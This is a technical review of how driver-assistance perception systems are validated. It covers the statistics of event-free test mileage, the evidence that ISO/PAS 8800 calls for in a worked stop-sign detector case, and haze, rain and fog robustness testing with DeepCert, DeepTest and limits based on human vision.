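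Repeated driving on the same road adds less evidence than the distance suggests. A manhole cover that causes no false alarm on the first pass will probably cause none on the hundredth, and 20 test cars in one fog bank encounter much the same fog. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* used recorded lidar data to test whether limits on wrong detections still held when a detector's settings were carried over to another condition, such as rain. Of 240 comparisons, 168 gave a definite answer when each frame counted as independent, but only 5 did when each continuous recording counted once. At a limit of 1 per cent, the zero-event rule requires at least 299 independent recordings just to choose a setting. The validation part of nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, has 150, of which 24 show rain in daylight.

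The assumption that no false braking occurs outside fog is the hardest to defend. If the system also brakes falsely once every 500,000 kilometres in other weather, its overall rate is about twice the target or more, yet it can still pass the fog test. If a developer allowed half of the permitted events to occur outside fog, checking that rate by driving would take about 6 million event-free kilometres, twice the distance that the fog test was meant to replace. The fog test therefore reduces the driving needed only if the developer can show in some other way, for example from the design of the sensors, that false alarms outside fog are practically impossible. A list of triggering conditions gives only limited support for that claim, since it may be incomplete.

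The Darmstadt study found no published work that justifies a specific reduction in test mileage from choosing difficult routes. It suggests importance sampling, in which testers seek out difficult conditions and then weight the results by how often those conditions occur in normal driving. The fog example does this with a single variable, but real routes differ in geometry, traffic, weather and much else, and a statistical link between a type of route and false alarms may not be causal. A simple way to reduce mileage with little risk is to leave out driving in which the system is certain to be inactive. For the AEB system in the 2019 annex, this means driving above 80 km/h.

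### Software updates

The formula also assumes that the rate stays constant, so all the kilometres must come from the same system. If a developer drives 2 million event-free kilometres and then installs a retrained detection network, the new network may trigger false braking at shapes that the old one ignored. Without evidence that the change cannot affect braking, both the total kilometre count and the fog kilometre count start at zero for the new version.

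Frequent software updates may prevent a road test from ever finishing. A fleet of 20 test cars, each driving 500 kilometres a day, needs 300 days to cover 3 million kilometres. If the software changes every 90 days, the fleet covers only 900,000 kilometres with each version.

Developers can reduce this problem by recording the raw sensor data and replaying it through each new software version. This method suits false braking because the replay only has to show whether the new software would have commanded the brakes. The Darmstadt study describes replay as common in industry and accepts it in place of a new road test if the developer has validated the replay and changed only software. Replacing or moving a camera changes the data it produces, and the study found no published method for showing that old recordings remain valid after such a change. Recordings also stop being an independent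 test of the software if engineers adjust it until it no longer brakes falsely on them.

### Are such targets attainable?

Driving a few million kilometres to test AEB is expensive but feasible. The same approach is impractical for the rarer, more serious events that matter at higher levels of automation. If the target were one fatal accident per 500 million kilometres, again an illustrative figure, the developer would need to drive 1.5 billion kilometres without one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 60 km/h would take more than 28 years to cover that distance. The Darmstadt study quotes a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification for automated driving, which suggests about as much road testing for Level 3 as for current Level 2 systems. That much testing is feasible, but it cannot by itself demonstrate a much lower accident rate.

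The study reviewed ten ways of reducing the required driving distance. One, extreme value analysis, measures how close the system came to a false alarm and extrapolates from the closest cases. In earlier research on collisions, it needed far less driving than the zero-event test, but the results depended heavily on how researchers measured closeness. The review concludes that every approach has substantial gaps and none can fully replace road driving. Its ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but the conclusion is more credible because it goes against Continental's interest in cheaper validation.

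Other researchers divide the overall target into smaller ones. In *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticise ISO 21448 for offering little quantitative guidance and derive perception requirements from the acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues propose a separate validation target, with its own confidence bounds, for each class of scenario that can cause a hazard.

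Smaller targets expose weak spots, but they also show how little data there is on rare conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divided the results of a camera-based object detector by weather and time of day and weighted each group by how often it occurred. The detector found about 65 per cent of people overall, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Even if those 22 were independent, the true figure could lie between about 8 and 45 per cent. The weighted average was the same as the ordinary one, because the weights came from the same dataset, but its uncertainty was about 21 times as large by the method's own measure. Labelling errors distort small groups most. When Herd and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some clear-day results as foggy dawn, the detector's estimated performance in fog improved noticeably.

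Customers' cars cover far greater distances than test drives do. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 12,000 kilometres a year, reaches 1.5 billion kilometres in 15 months. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, under which manufacturers monitor cars after release and can check whether their risk estimate was right. They can do this only if the cars record the relevant events, and other road users are already exposed to any hazards the test drives missed while the data is being collected.

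## A stop-sign detector: the evidence ISO/PAS 8800 asks for

Road tests measure the behaviour of the whole vehicle, but ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for evidence about the network itself. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) shows what this evidence can look like for a traffic-sign detector. Richard Hawkins, a specialist in safety cases at the University of York, wrote the use case for the British Standards Institution a month after ISO published the specification. The use case is an illustration and does not describe a product. It covers a single pass through the development process, leaves out some of the requirements and assumes that other work deals with hardware faults.

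The detector receives images from a video camera. A first stage evens out the brightness and removes noise. It can also reject images that are too dark or too noisy, and a rejection may trigger a safe state in the vehicle. The network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. The vehicle adds the result to a database of tracked objects, combines it with other information and decides how to act.

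### From missed signs to video frames

Work under ISO/PAS 8800 begins with the safety requirements that the vehicle-level analysis assigned to the AI system. Developers must refine the definition of the input space, which is the set of all inputs the system may receive. Hawkins describes the input space both by meaning, using the ODD, and by data format, such as image size and resolution. Developers must also trace every refined requirement to a source, which can be an assigned safety requirement, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. Fog and glare are possible causes of this kind, so they lead to requirements on the network.

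In the example, the vehicle-level analysis sets a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Developers divide this by the number of stop signs a car meets over that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing one. The camera records each sign in many frames, so they also decide in how many of them the network must find it. Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- SR1: the network detects a stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
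- SR2: where there is no stop sign, the probability that the network reports none is above 99 per cent per frame.
- SR3: the detected position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

Hawkins does not give the permissible number of misses, the speed or the frame rate behind these figures. At an assumed speed of 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, and a camera running at an assumed 25 frames per second records 144 frames in that time. SR1 then allows about seven misses. If each frame had an independent 5 per cent chance of a miss, ten misses in a row would occur about once in 10 trillion sequences of ten frames.

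In bad weather, misses are correlated from frame to frame, because fog that hides a sign in one frame is still there in the next. A detector that detects 19 of 20 signs in every frame and misses the other one in every frame also scores 95 per cent over all frames. With that detector, a car that passes 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles would miss five of them completely. SR1 therefore needs a limit for each sign as well as an average over frames.

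SR2 has the same weakness. An error rate of 1 per cent at 25 frames per second means one false detection every four seconds, so the vehicle must wait for several detections before it brakes. Waiting filters out isolated errors, but it does not help much if the network mistakes an advertising board, one of Hawkins's examples of a confusing object, for a stop sign in every frame.

### One score for three requirements

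The next step is to turn the three requirements into one that developers can train and test a network against. Hawkins's requirement, MLR1, is a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 for stop signs.

To compute the score, testers compare each predicted box with the labelled one by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU), and a detection counts as correct if its IoU is above a cut-off, often 0.5. Testers then lower the detector's confidence threshold step by step and plot precision (the share of detections that are correct) against recall (the share of signs found). The area under this curve is the average precision, and mAP is its mean over all classes of object. If stop signs are the only class, mAP equals the average precision.

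Hawkins notes that developers must justify why the chosen threshold satisfies SR1, SR2 and SR3. A threshold of 0.90 does not guarantee this. For example, a detector might find the sign in 90 of every 100 frames and never report a false one. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and counts as zero beyond that, so its average precision is 0.90. The detector meets MLR1 but fails SR1, which requires 95 per cent. Average precision also covers every confidence threshold, although the car uses only one.

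The link to SR3 is even weaker. Hawkins proposes calculating distances from the video images to show that a box accurate enough for the mAP requirement is also accurate enough for the 1.2-metre limit, but reports no result from this check. For example, in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a sign 0.75 metres wide appears 18.75 pixels wide at 80 metres. If the predicted box is one pixel too small in width and height, a calculation from its size puts the sign at 84.5 metres, an error of 4.5 metres. The IoU is still about 0.90, so the detection counts as correct under the usual cut-off. The vehicle would need a second source of distance, such as a map or a series of frames, to meet SR3.

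Other researchers have found the same gap in the specification. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, point out that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from vehicle safety down to AI metrics but gives no specific method for it. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, the specification assumes that developers have already broken down the vehicle's acceptance criterion into error rates for the AI component, which they have not done for Level 3 systems. All the later tests of the stop-sign detector use the 0.90 threshold, so a weak derivation of it affects them all.

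### Six features and 1,728 combinations

Under the robustness requirement, MLR2, the detector must keep its mAP of 0.90 over the following conditions. Hawkins calls the list simplified.

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration of the sign | none, 10%, 50% |
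| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

The levels of rain and fog have no units, so two testers could disagree about whether a given downpour is medium or high.

MLR2 requires a robustness test rather than a pure invariance test. A detector whose mAP falls from 0.98 in clear weather to 0.91 in heavy rain passes, although its output has changed for many images, and MLR2 does not limit that change. The detector could find a sign in one frame and miss it in the next as the rain varies, and the tracking software would have to handle this.

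In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) applied ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. They corrupted the input data and compared the new estimates with the network's own estimates from intact data. They call this robustness testing, but by the definitions used here it measures invariance. The results also show that the size of an input change is a poor guide to its effect. Forcing a single bit to zero could distort the temperature data more than the voltage or current data, yet temperature faults changed the estimates least.

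The six features give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Hawkins's data requirements include samples of every viable combination. The use case has about 52,000 images in 43 sign classes. If these were spread evenly, there would be about 30 images per combination, and fewer than one per combination for each class.

Not every combination is viable. If glare comes only from the sun, for instance, it will hardly occur in the dark or in the thickest fog. Leaving out those cases reduces the number of combinations to 1,080, which helps only a little:

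| Division of 52,000 images | Groups | Images per group | Images per group and sign class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, ambient light and obscuration only | 36 | 1,444 | 34 |
| Six features, no sun glare in the dark or in high fog | 1,080 | 48 | 1.1 |
| Six features, all combinations | 1,728 | 30 | 0.7 |

To show at 95 per cent confidence that the detector finds at least 95 per cent of stop signs in one combination, developers need 59 independent images without a miss, by the same reasoning as for event-free driving. For 1,080 combinations, that is about 63,700 images of stop signs alone. A balanced set of 52,000 images contains about 1,200 images of stop signs, or one or two per combination. These can show that the developers have not forgotten a condition, but are far too few to measure how well the detector performs under it. Developers could instead test groups of two or three features,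 as in the first row of the table, if they can argue that larger combinations bring no new problems.

The images may also be less varied than their number suggests. Hawkins does not name the dataset, but its description fits the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes this benchmark as 51,840 images in 43 classes, taken from about ten hours of daytime driving. It contains 30 images of each of 1,728 physical signs, and there happen to be 1,728 combinations. If this is the dataset, it has no real images of signs at night, and an even spread would leave each combination with 30 images of a single physical sign. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik's *GTSRB dataset* page, each image shows one sign with a narrow border. Such images suit a network that only has to classify signs, but a detector also has to find signs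 in a full road scene.

### Data requirements and synthetic weather

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to define a lifecycle for their datasets, from collection to maintenance. They have to analyse how gaps in the data could violate a safety requirement, specify countermeasures and trace each data requirement to the AI safety requirements. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine dataset properties from the specification, including accuracy, representativeness and traceability, and explains two in detail, completeness and independence. A dataset is complete if it covers the input space, the safety-critical scenarios and plausible disturbances, so a set without night images is incomplete for a car that drives at night. Datasets are independent if no information leaks between them, as happens when neighbouring video frames are split between the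 training and test sets.

Hawkins sets five data requirements (DR) and describes a check for each:

| Requirement | Check in the use case |
|---|---|
| DR1: images representative of the vehicle's camera | Different camera, but comparable performance and identical resolution |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | Removal of irrelevant German signs |
| DR3: boxes that enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for labelling staff and random checks of their work |
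| DR4: equal numbers of every UK sign | One merged class for rare wildlife warnings, fewer speed-limit signs |
| DR5: samples of every viable combination of features | Synthetic images where real ones are lacking |

DR4 also requires British signs that German roads lack, and removing German signs does not add them. For internal testing, the developers set aside 20 per cent of the images in each class, but Hawkins does not say whether they kept all images of one physical sign together. With 30 images per sign and a random split, the chance that all 30 land in the same set is about 0.1 per cent. Nearly every sign in the test set would then also be in the training set, and the test would partly measure how well the model remembers signs it has already seen. Stallkamp and colleagues prevented this in their benchmark by assigning all images of a sign to the same set.

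The check on DR5 found too few samples with heavy rain. In the use case, developers fill such gaps with a simple mathematical model for fog and with generative AI for rain and glare. They inspect random samples of the AI-generated images to check that they are relevant and accurate. An inspector can notice if the generator has turned a stop sign into something else, but it is much harder to judge by eye whether the rain blurs the image as real rain would on this lens. Skoglund and colleagues write that the entire process of generating synthetic data needs validation and a comparison with real data, but Hawkins reports no such comparison.

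### Choosing a model and testing it again

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify that their chosen AI technology can meet the safety requirements. Hawkins uses YOLO ("you only look once"), a type of detector with a track record in automated driving, and starts from a network used for perception in an autonomous truck. The developers retrain this network to produce many variants and keep those that meet MLR1 and MLR2 on the internal test data. They then select a variant with the best balance between false and missed detections and record their reasons in a log.

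This kind of selection favours lucky results. Suppose 100 variants all have a true mAP of 0.89, and the measured score varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 16 will score 0.90 or more by chance. Testing on a dataset that was not used in the selection corrects for this.

The verification set in the use case is such a dataset, and people outside the development team create it. It contains additional images at the extremes of each feature. It also includes combinations that experts consider hard for human drivers or for earlier automated systems, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a suitable combination of methods to derive test cases:

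- analysis of the requirements
- equivalence classes, meaning groups of inputs that should have the same effect
- boundary values
- error guessing from experience.

Every test case needs pass and fail criteria, and developers have to test both the separate components and the integrated AI system. The use case ends before the final validation, which must confirm that the assigned safety requirements hold once the system is in the vehicle.

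For the hardest conditions, the testers again had to rely on altered images. New testers can still use an old fog formula, and a network trained on that formula may pass the test without being able to handle real fog. According to *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends both data augmentation (adding altered copies of images to the training data) and robustness testing. If both use the same formula, the test provides little independent evidence. Even a modest set of real photographs taken in measured fog would be more convincing.

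### How DeepCert finds the failing haze level

Hawkins considers fog particularly difficult for the camera, so the verification includes a search for the amount of haze at which the detector fails. The tool for this comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. DeepCert adds haze to every pixel of an image:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

Here x is the original colour, C is the colour of the haze and ε is its strength, from 0 (image unchanged) to 1 (a single solid colour). Contrast is proportional to 1 − ε. For example, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), light grey haze at 0.8 with ε at 0.5 changes the letters from 0.9 to 0.85 and their background from 0.3 to 0.55, which halves the contrast.

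For each image that the network classifies correctly without haze, DeepCert searches for the failing level by repeated halving. It first tests ε = 0.5, then continues between 0.5 and 1 if the classification is still correct, or between 0 and 0.5 if it is not. After nine halvings, the remaining interval is narrower than 0.002. Repeating this for all images gives a curve of the network's accuracy against haze.

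If the network gets an image right without haze, the search on that image tests invariance, because the answer stays correct only as long as it doesn't change. The full curve measures robustness, because it also includes the images the network gets wrong without haze.

The halving method assumes that if the network misclassifies an image at one haze level, it will also misclassify it at every higher level. That is usually true, but Paterson and colleagues found an exception in a set of everyday images. Their network misclassified one image at a haze level of 0.07, classified it correctly at 0.18 and misclassified it again at 0.365. Because the search found a correct classification at 0.25, it tested no lower levels and reported 0.365 rather than 0.07.

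DeepCert can also use formal verification, which checks all haze levels up to a limit p at once. A program called Marabou treats the network as a set of equations and searches for a haze level ε between 0 and p at which a wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. If it proves that none exists, the network classifies the image correctly at every level up to p. This method detected the early failure at 0.07.

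The guarantee takes a lot of computing and covers only one image and this haze formula. Marabou can analyse only certain types of network and image change. Paterson and colleagues ran it on 30 images for each of four small, simple networks. On the two that classified traffic signs, its results matched those of ordinary testing for every image.

### What a haze limit of 0.5 means

Model 3b, the detector selected in the use case, keeps its mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues built DeepCert for networks that classify 32 × 32 pixel images, and they measured accuracy instead of mAP. One of their models, which classified speed-limit signs, was also called 3B. Hawkins does not say whether the two models are related, how he adapted DeepCert to a detector, or which part of the result comes from formal verification.

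Every detector must fail at some haze level, because at a haze level of 1 the image contains no sign. But MLR2 requires a score of 0.90 even in "high" fog, and Hawkins does not define high fog on the haze scale. If high fog lies above 0.5, the detector meets MLR2 only in part of its input space.

ISO/PAS 8800 provides for this outcome. Developers must identify the cases in which the AI system does not fully conform to its safety requirements, or fulfils them only in part of the input space, and report them to the team responsible for the wider system. That team can add other measures or restrict the function. In the closing pages, Hawkins lists more data, design changes and further requirements as possible responses, and also suggests renegotiating the requirement so that the system only has to operate up to "a certain level of fog".

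A haze level of 0.5 is not a usable limit for that negotiation, because the use case does not convert it into metres of visibility. The conversion depends on the distance to the sign. In the usual optical model of fog, the share of an object's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with distance, and the visibility V is the distance at which 5 per cent remains. For a sign at distance d, this gives:

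1 − ε = 0.05^(d/V)

Setting ε = 0.5 gives V ≈ 4.3d. Haze of 0.5 means a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but only about 86 metres for a sign 20 metres away. With a visibility of 200 metres, a sign 80 metres away has a haze level of 0.70, well outside the range in which the detector passed. The level falls to 0.5 when the car is about 46 metres from the sign.

On this estimate, the detector may not meet SR1 in moderate fog, since SR1 requires detection from 80 metres. A lower speed limit in fog could make up for the shorter range. A car braking gently at 3 m/s² needs about 82 metres to stop from 80 km/h but only 32 metres from 50 km/h, not counting any delay before it brakes. Only the team responsible for the whole vehicle can decide whether to set such a speed limit, and it needs the detector's range in fog, in metres, to do so.

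Hawkins's second criterion for fog is that the detector should be no worse at spotting stop signs than a competent human driver. Checking this requires measurements of human performance, but the use case contains none, and its closing pages do not return to the subject. Requiring an mAP of 0.90 is not a substitute for the comparison. In light fog, a driver may find nearly every sign, so that requirement could be too weak. In very dense fog, a driver may find none, and the requirement would be impossible to meet.

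Hawkins also reports a curve for only one of the six features, haze. Paterson and colleagues found that one of their networks was relatively robust to haze but performed poorly when they changed the contrast. The haze result is therefore weak evidence about rain or glare, and also about combinations of features, because DeepCert varies one feature at a time.

### Unintended functionality and other evidence

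Developers also have to provide evidence for "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". Experiments with DeepCert found an example of an unintended property. The two most accurate networks seemed almost immune to haze on one of the seven classes of speed-limit sign. Both assigned a solid-colour image to that class, so their answers stayed correct even when the sign had disappeared completely.

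A stop-sign detector with the same habit would report stop signs everywhere in dense fog, and it would score well on a test that used only images of stop signs. A simple check is to add the same haze to images without a stop sign and count the false detections. The mAP score reflects this error only if the test set contains such images. A network could also learn to recognise the junction behind the sign instead of the sign. Developers could test for that by putting the sign in front of different backgrounds and removing it from its usual ones. Hawkins describes no separate test for unintended behaviour, although he says that the use case does not address every requirement.

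The contents list in ISO's free preview of ISO/PAS 8800 covers a much wider range of evidence than the haze test. An August 2024 draft from ISO also lists the subsections of Annex G, which covers architectural and development measures.

| Kind of evidence | Place in the document | Counterpart in the use case |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of evidence for the assurance argument | 8.5.2 | Argument that links requirements, data and test results |
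| Dataset safety analysis | 11.4.3 | Checks against DR1 to DR5 |
| Virtual and physical testing | 12.5.5 | Synthetic fog, rain and glare, but no tests on the road |
| Field data collection | 14.7 | None described |
| Verifying feature selection | G.4.5 (draft) | None described |
| Attention or saliency maps | G.4.7 (draft) | None described |
| Dynamic environment monitoring | G.5.1 (draft) | Rejection of images that are too dark or too noisy |

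Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output, so they could reveal a detector that relies on the junction rather than the sign. Annex G is informative, so developers do not have to apply its measures. How far a project can do without them depends on its assurance argument and on the assessors who challenge it.

Of these, this detector most needs monitoring in operation, because a restriction to light fog works only if the car can recognise when the fog has become too thick. The image rejection stage could do this, but the examples Hawkins gives for it are poor lighting, noise and camera damage. A foggy image can be bright, free of noise and taken by an undamaged camera, so it could pass all three checks. The stage would need a separate measure of visibility, which the developers would also have to test in real fog.

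## Added rain and fog: testing whether a network's output stays the same

The haze test of the stop-sign detector is one of a family of tests that use software to add bad weather to ordinary road images. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) applied this approach in *DeepTest* to three networks that steer a car directly from camera images. The networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, had come second, third and sixth in a self-driving challenge held by Udacity, an online school.

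### DeepTest's rule and the violations it found

Tian and colleagues brightened images by adding a constant to every pixel and raised contrast by multiplying every pixel by a constant. Their brightness settings only made images brighter, so this part of the test did not cover dusk. They blurred images with four standard filters and added rain and fog with combinations of Photoshop filters. They also shifted, rotated, scaled and sheared images to imitate a different camera position.

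The simplest rule would be that the steering angle must stay identical. Tian and colleagues considered this too strict, because a car can follow the same road safely at slightly different angles. Their rule allows an error of up to a multiple of the network's original error:

(θ_label − θ_changed)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ_label is the correct angle for the image, and θ_changed is the angle the network outputs for the changed image. MSE is the network's mean squared error on the unchanged images, and λ sets the tolerance.

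The main results use λ = 5, which is a generous tolerance. The networks give the steering angle on a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees. If the errors are on the same scale, Rambo's MSE of 0.05 allows a squared error of 0.25, which is an error of 0.5, or 12.5 degrees. The rule allows larger errors for less accurate networks, so Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, can be off by almost 18 degrees.

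With this tolerance, the researchers counted 6,339 violations:

| Change to the image | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Blur, brightness, contrast | 131 | 71 | 26 |
| Shift, rotation, scaling, shear | 21 | 58 | 23 |
| Combinations found by a guided search | 89 | 65 | 666 |
| **Total** | **1,092** | **393** | **4,854** |

The guided search looked for pairs of changes that activated parts of the network earlier images had not. The researchers reviewed the violations by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms, in which the steering was safe.

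The totals depend heavily on λ. Raising it from 1 to 10 cut the number of rain violations from 6,133 to 63, but fog violations fell only from 9,018 to 2,801, so many of the errors in fog were large. At λ = 5, most of the fog violations came from Rambo, which had no violations in the contrast test. That test only raised contrast, whereas fog lowers it. Fog also reduces the differences between successive images, which Rambo uses to steer. These effects may explain the result, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

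Another rule lowered the counts for blur, brightness and the other simple changes. The researchers counted a setting only if the network's average error stayed within 0.03 of its original value, to exclude changes that alter the correct answer, such as a large rotation. But the rule also excludes any change that makes the network fail on most images, so a blur that ruined the steering on every image would add nothing to the total.

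Tian and colleagues also retrained Epoch with some of the rain and fog images. Its error on the rest fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. The retraining and test images came from the same filters, so this is weak evidence that Epoch would steer better in real fog.

### Newer tests, up to a real car

Many later tests use generative AI to change the weather in an image. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, describes one that varies the density and direction of fog, on the assumption that neither should affect the steering angle. This assumption holds only while the road is visible. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion XL to create test images for a steering network. Such a generator can produce more realistic rain than a filter, but it may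 also move a lane marking or remove a car, which changes the correct output.

Several projects therefore check whether a test is valid before they count a failure. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (2024) first removed conditions that would change the correct driving action, leaving 52. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to derive metamorphic relations from traffic rules and measures how many of the generated tests are valid. These relations can specify that the output should change. For example, if a rule requires drivers to slow down in heavy rain, a network that keeps the same speed should fail. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) includes consistency checks in a larger testing loop, where their results help decide what to test next.

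All of these tests judge a network's output, but small errors repeated from image to image can add up on the road. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres steers 1 degree too far to the left in every frame on a straight road. After 20 metres, it is about 1.2 metres off course. A much larger error in a single frame might have no visible effect.

Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined this difference on a real Volkswagen Passat. They collected 41 changes to camera images and 31 changes to lidar data, including rain, fog, snow and glare. They applied these changes first to recorded data, then to recordings replayed on the car's computers, and finally to live sensor data while the car drove itself. The test road was a 450-metre city street with a 30 km/h speed limit, parked cars and no lane markings.

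The live tests used simpler weather models because full physical simulation of the lidar data was too slow. In these models, a lidar point at distance d survives with probability e^(−αd), where α sets the severity. With α at 0.02 per metre, about 67 per cent of points survive at 20 metres, but only 20 per cent at 80 metres. The software also adds false echoes close to the car.

Some changes that seemed mild on recorded data led to lane departures or collisions when the car was driving. Others strongly affected the network's scores but had little visible effect on the driving. Scores on recorded images were therefore not enough to identify the most harmful changes. The test covered only one street and two driving systems, so it cannot show how common such mismatches are, but it shows that a small average steering error is not enough evidence that steering is safe.

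Real photographs avoid the problem of unrealistic rain, but there are few of them. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), the Foggy Driving test set has only 101 images. Real photographs also rarely come in exact pairs showing the same scene with and without fog, because traffic moves before the weather changes. They therefore suit robustness tests better than invariance tests.

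*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests the robustness of five detectors, trained only on clear daytime scenes, using 3,134 real images of fog, rain, snow and night. The detectors' mAP fell by up to 62.9 per cent at night. DETR, the least robust of the five, kept 69 per cent of its clear-weather score on average across the four conditions.

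These losses partly reflect factors other than the weather. The clear and bad-weather images came from different datasets, so the cameras and locations may also differ. The fog images contain 2,134 cars but only 23 buses, and both classes count equally in the average, so missing a few buses can noticeably change the fog score.

### Agreement is not correctness

An invariance test has a more basic weakness than unrealistic rain. Suppose a detector processes an image of a pedestrian in clear weather and the same image with added fog. There are four possible outcomes:

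| Clear image | Foggy image | Invariance test | Answer in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian found | Pedestrian found | Pass | Right |
| Pedestrian found | Pedestrian missed | Fail | Wrong |
| Pedestrian missed | Pedestrian missed | Pass | Wrong |
| Pedestrian missed | Pedestrian found | Fail | Right |

The test passes a detector that misses the pedestrian both times and fails one that finds the pedestrian only in fog.

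The same weakness can lead a developer to choose the wrong detector. Suppose detector A finds 90 of 100 pedestrians in clear weather. In fog it misses the same ten and two more, so 98 per cent of its outputs stay the same and it finds 88 pedestrians. Detector B finds 96 in clear weather. In fog it misses the same four and four more, so 96 per cent of its outputs stay the same and it finds 92. A developer who relied only on an invariance test would choose detector A, which misses more pedestrians in both conditions.

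The rule in *DeepTest* avoids this problem because it compares the new steering angle with the correct one. By the definitions used here, the rule is a robustness test whose tolerance is based on the network's performance, although Tian and colleagues call it a metamorphic relation.

### Using human vision to set the range

Developers also have to decide how much rain or fog to add. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring how much distortion people tolerate and holding the network to two requirements within that range. Correctness-preservation requires the network to be at least as accurate on distorted images as on the originals. Prediction-preservation requires its answers to stay the same as often as they do under barely noticeable changes.

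They compared different kinds of distortion on a scale of visual change based on an existing measure of image quality. A value of 0 means that people notice no change or see the image better, and values near 1 mean that almost all the visual information is gone. The scale depends on the changed image rather than the software setting, because the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture and hide one in a bright picture.

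About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participants then had to choose between "car" and "not car". For each of eight distortions, the researchers used 1,000 pairs of original and distorted images and collected five answers per image, for a total of 80,000 answers. They set each limit at the point where human performance became significantly worse:

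| Distortion | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Red, green and blue values | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The two limits can be far apart. When contrast changed, people began to give different answers at 0.28, but their accuracy did not drop significantly until 0.77. This can happen if about as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

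None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements at 95 per cent confidence, but the accuracy losses were often small. Gaussian noise reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent. The largest loss occurred in a second experiment with very low-resolution images, where changes in contrast reduced one network's accuracy from 99.4 to 91.3 per cent.

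The pass mark is also very strict. A network passes only if the results show with 95 per cent confidence that distortion causes no loss of accuracy, so one that was exactly as accurate on distorted images as on clean ones would pass only about one time in 20. Allowing a small loss, fixed before the test, would make the result more informative.

Both requirements compare a network with its own performance under easy conditions, which can produce odd rankings. With Gaussian noise, 99.7 per cent of one network's answers stayed the same, the highest share among the six networks compared. The network still ranked fifth for prediction-preservation because its own target was 99.8 per cent.

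For the same reason, these requirements do not ensure that a detector finds enough pedestrians. A detector that finds 60 per cent of pedestrians in both clear weather and frost meets the correctness requirement, because frost has not made it worse. If it misses the same pedestrians each time, it also meets the other requirement. The human-tolerated range helps developers decide how far to test, but they still need a minimum accuracy, such as the mAP of 0.90 for the stop-sign detector.

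The eight distortions do not include rain or fog, and the task was only to say whether a picture showed a car. Hu and colleagues expect the method to work for object detection, but did not test this. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to 14 distortions, from the unchanged image to the complete loss of visible information. It found a larger gap in robustness between people and networks than earlier tests had shown. Some distortions affected people in similar ways, which could reduce the number of human experiments needed.

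### Does the human limit suit a car?

Human vision can reasonably serve as a minimum standard. If people can recognise a car in a distorted image, the image still contains enough information, so the developer cannot excuse a failure by claiming that the task was impossible. But testing should not stop automatically at the human limit, because a camera may record a difference in brightness too faint for a person to notice, and software can amplify it.

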